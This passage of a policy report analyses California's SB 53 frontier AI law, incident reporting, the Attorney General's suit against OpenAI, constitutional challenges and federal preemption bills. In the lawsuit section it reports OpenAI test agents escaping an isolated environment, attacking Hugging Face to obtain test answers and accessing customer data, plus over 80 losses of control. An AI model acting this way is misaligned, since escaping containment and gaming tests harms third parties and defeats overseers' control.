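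The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders also have a hard time tracking incident reports, because companies file them confidentially. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027, but these may be of little use for judging how often models misbehave, because the law requires companies to report so few kinds of incidents.

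Officials may also struggle to use the information they receive. Phillips-Robins and Singer say that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets out how to analyze incident reports or companies' accounts of internal use. Ziosi also wants California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. The report is broadly sympathetic to SB 53, and some of its contributors now have a stake in the outcome. One works for the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

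### California sues OpenAI under older laws

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing experimental models' hacking skills, and the agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the test answers. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

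Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. He also says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 cases to the public. He complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

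The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows suits over public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53, although the case looks like one for that law.

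This choice does not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, or that Bonta believes it did. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on a violation of another statute, possibly SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids if those policies were part of the company's published framework.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties in the new suit could be smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Bonta is suing two OpenAI entities, so if the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted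 each customer whom OpenAI misled as a violation.

Many of the 80 cases may also have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty, unless they involved deception serious enough to report. A loss of control is reportable only if someone is hurt, and Hugging Face's losses involved data. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because New York copied the same definition. The broader reporting rules in New York's June bill might have covered more of the cases.

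The EU's AI Act has a similar problem. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty is uncertain, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI left one incident from May 2026 unreported and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

If Bonta wins the order he wants, it could affect people far outside California, because OpenAI would have to change how it tests models that can attack computers anywhere. That would be a Sacramento effect, but it would come from general business law, so other states could attempt something similar without their own SB 53. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June over allegedly harmful products, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*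 announced a joint demand by several states for answers about the July intrusion.

Private groups have even more reason to use the older law, because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and asks for court orders against all five companies.

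## Can developers move, sue or get Congress to override the law?

A developer that dislikes SB 53 could leave California, ask a court to strike the law down, or persuade Congress to override it. Moving would probably achieve little, and the outcome of a lawsuit would be uncertain. Congress could override most of the law with one statute, but none of the several proposals to do so has passed.

### Moving out of California

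The enacted text of SB 53, which CalMatters reproduces, defines a frontier developer by the size of the model it trains. The definition doesn't depend on where the developer trains the model, where it has its offices, or even whether it does business in California. On the face of the text, a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to publish its safety framework and report incidents.

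Courts might read such broad wording more narrowly. The California Supreme Court presumes that a state statute does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature showed that it meant to, and SB 53 never explicitly mentions conduct outside the state. A company in Austin could argue that the act covers only work done in California. The state would reply that the act is meant to protect Californians from harm that a model could cause from anywhere, so a limit based on where the engineers work would defeat its purpose. That reply is convincing for a developer with Californian customers, but much less so for one that trains a model in Texas and offers it to nobody in California.

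Moving staff could matter more for the whistleblower protections, which are part of California's Labor Code. An employee who lives and works in Texas would have a harder time invoking them.

The tech industry was warning of an exodus before SB 53. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener, who sponsored both bills, answered that leaving would not help, because SB 1047 applied to companies doing business in the state wherever they were headquartered. He added that the tech industry had wrongly predicted the same thing about California's privacy law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also dismissed the threats as a negotiating tactic.

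Wiener is right that moving does not free a company from the current law, but a company might still move because it fears the next one, and founders might start their companies elsewhere. California would then lose jobs and tax revenue, though not necessarily its authority over the models.

There is little sign of developers leaving California over AI safety law. The best-known recent departures are X and SpaceX. Elon Musk said in July 2024 that he would move their headquarters to Texas, and he blamed a California law that stops school districts from requiring teachers to tell parents about a child's gender identity. A month later he publicly supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

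A developer that gave up its Californian customers, rather than just moving its offices, would have a much better argument that California has no authority over it. But it would lose sales in California, which the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes as the world's fourth-largest economy, and would have to keep its models out of other companies' products there. Since SB 53 mostly requires documents, complying is almost certainly cheaper.

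### Suing over interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not burden this trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Opponents of state AI laws argue that this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, prevents California from setting rules for an industry that operates nationwide.

The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows confined in small pens. Californians get almost all their pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost of bigger pens. The producers, who did not claim that California favored its own farmers, argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine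 justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his opinion that many ordinary state laws affect how people behave elsewhere.

The producers lost more narrowly on a second argument. Under a test from a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a court may strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices voted 5 to 4 against letting this claim proceed, though the five in the majority disagreed among themselves about why. Six justices still thought courts should weigh burdens against benefits in at least some cases.

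SB 53 shares the features that helped California defend its pork law. It treats a developer in Texas like one in San Francisco, so a challenger would probably have to rely on the *Pike* test and show that writing safety documents and reporting incidents burdens interstate trade clearly more than it benefits Californians. That is hard to show because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

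SB 53 is more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the pork law in one respect, because its text covers even developers with no customers in California. The pork law applied only to meat sold in the state, and Gorsuch's opinion distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions among people with no connection to the state. FPF thinks New York's RAISE Act may be more likely to survive a challenge because of its territorial limit.

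A court would probably not strike down the whole act over this weakness. Under SB 53, if a court finds one application of the law invalid, the others remain in force. A judge could exempt a company with no ties to California and still apply the law to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have their headquarters in the state.

### Suing over free speech

The First Amendment may be a greater threat to SB 53, because the law depends heavily on making companies publish information. Freedom of speech includes a right not to speak. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more skeptical of laws that make a company give its opinion on a contested subject.

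In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that parts of two California laws probably violated this principle. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online services to assess the risk that children would see harmful content and plan how to reduce it.

A challenger could argue that SB 53 also compels opinions, since experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. California could reply that the earlier laws concerned which speech companies should allow, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds. California probably has the better argument, but the legislature made the law more vulnerable to this challenge by regulating through disclosure,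 which also made it easier to pass.

Musk's AI company, xAI, is testing similar arguments against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Simpson reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that the company sued in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI says the law forces it to speak and destroys its trade secrets by showing competitors how it builds its datasets. The district court refused to block the law while the case proceeded, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In April 2026 it also sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the state's AI Act, which deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

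The California case matters more for SB 53. Simpson warns that it could invalidate or weaken transparency laws across the country. If xAI won only on trade secrets, SB 53 would be fairly safe, because it lets developers redact them. A broad ruling on compelled speech would be much worse for California. The confidential incident reports might survive even that, since businesses in many industries have to report accidents to regulators. The district court's refusal is encouraging for the state, but it is an early ruling that settles little.

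The federal government can sue as well. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. No suit against SB 53 itself, by the task force or by a company, has been widely reported. Developers have little reason to sue, since the law costs them little, Anthropic endorsed it, and a company that sued would be publicly attacking a safety law.

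### Floors, ceilings and pauses

Congress can override SB 53 even if the law is constitutional. A valid federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

The effect on California would depend on whether Congress set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a federal floor. The act does set a floor for factories and power plants, but its rules for new cars are a ceiling with an exception for California. The center also distinguishes preemption from a moratorium, which pauses state authority without requiring a federal standard to replace it.

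In the Carnegie Endowment's summary of the dispute, supporters of preemption say that differing state rules would slow innovation. Opponents reply that experimentation is worth more than uniformity while the technology is changing so quickly. The supporters' argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state laws share most of their definitions. SB 53 applies similar reasoning within California by overriding any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

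### Trying to stop the states without a federal standard

The first proposals in Congress would have restrained states without giving the public comparable federal protection. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 36 states wrote to Congress to oppose this, according to the California Attorney General. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on that attempt in December.

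Trump's executive order followed within weeks. It cannot displace SB 53 by itself, because a president cannot override state law without authority from the Constitution or Congress. Instead, it pressures states through the task force and by restricting federal funding for those that enforce certain AI laws.

The Federal Communications Commission had tried another approach in September 2025, when it asked whether state AI laws were obstructing telecommunications services. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the agency has no authority over information services such as AI. Federal contracts may be a more practical tool for the administration. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so an agency might be able to write terms that excuse a company from some disclosures.

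Despite this, states were regulating AI more six months after Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois passed its frontier AI law the following month.

### Offering federal rules in exchange

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which paired preemption with federal rules. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy models, according to ArcaMax. Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the bill would displace and also singled out the state frontier safety laws. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year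 preemption of state laws* (2026).

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption of state law. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June version, endorsed the revision, according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

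The new bill would still remove most of SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It says the bill is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The summary mentions no three-year limit.

### A federal copy that California could not change

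The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also make much of SB 53 national law. The bill defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words, uses the same computing threshold and requires the same kind of published safety framework. It is stricter on several points.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
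| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it kills or injures someone | Reportable without any injury |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, and more for defying an emergency order |
| Power to suspend a dangerous model | No | Yes, for the Secretary of Commerce |

The federal definition could cover many of the 80 losses of control that Bonta alleges at OpenAI. A large developer that failed to publish a framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the federal bill, but at most $1 million under California's law if a court counted the failure as one violation.

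California would still lose the power to revise the rules. Today, if researchers found that models trained with less computing power had become dangerous, the state legislature could lower SB 53's threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the federal threshold but not lower it, so lowering it would take another act of Congress. The same official would set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. An administration hostile to regulation could set weak requirements, and California could not impose stricter ones.

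There might also be a gap at the start, because developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If the bar on state rules took effect immediately, SB 53's publication duties would end before the federal ones replaced them.

Some state powers would remain. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the federal law. The bill also preserves "generally applicable" laws, which should protect at least the parts of Bonta's suit against OpenAI that do not depend on SB 53. But the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* warns that experts disagree about what that phrase means in preemption bills. A company could argue that a court order telling it how to test frontier models is AI regulation, even if the statute behind the order never mentions AI.

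SB 53's whistleblower protections may survive too, since the summary does not list them among the subjects closed to states. That would matter because the FRONTIER Act has none of its own. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the new federal office. It also argues that displacing named state laws is a gamble because the federal replacement might not survive review.

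California's members of Congress helped block federal privacy laws that would have stopped states from setting stricter rules. They may be less united on AI. The FRONTIER Act's original backers include two Californians, Obernolte and the Democrat Scott Peters, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

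### The Senate draft and the midterms

By September, senators were negotiating a larger bargain. A draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks were the most likely route to legislation in 2026, but the negotiators disagreed about how far to go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

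In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. But in September 2026 it said it would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and also support state legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The two aims are compatible under OpenAI's strategy of reverse federalism, because Congress can more easily replace state laws with a single federal law if the state laws match.

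A competing House proposal would still let states set stricter rules than the federal government. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards, so state authority has some Republican support. The sponsors have not yet introduced the bill, and how much room states get would depend on its final wording.

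SB 53 could work alongside federal minimum standards without making companies report incidents twice. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal rule instead, but breaking that rule would also violate SB 53.

The November elections improved the prospects for a federal floor. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive but that a federal standard could follow. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

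Democratic control of Congress does not guarantee a floor, since Trahan, a Democrat, helped write a ceiling. Ordinary legislation also needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto it. Supporters of a ceiling and supporters of a floor may each be able to block the other's bill, which would leave SB 53 in force.
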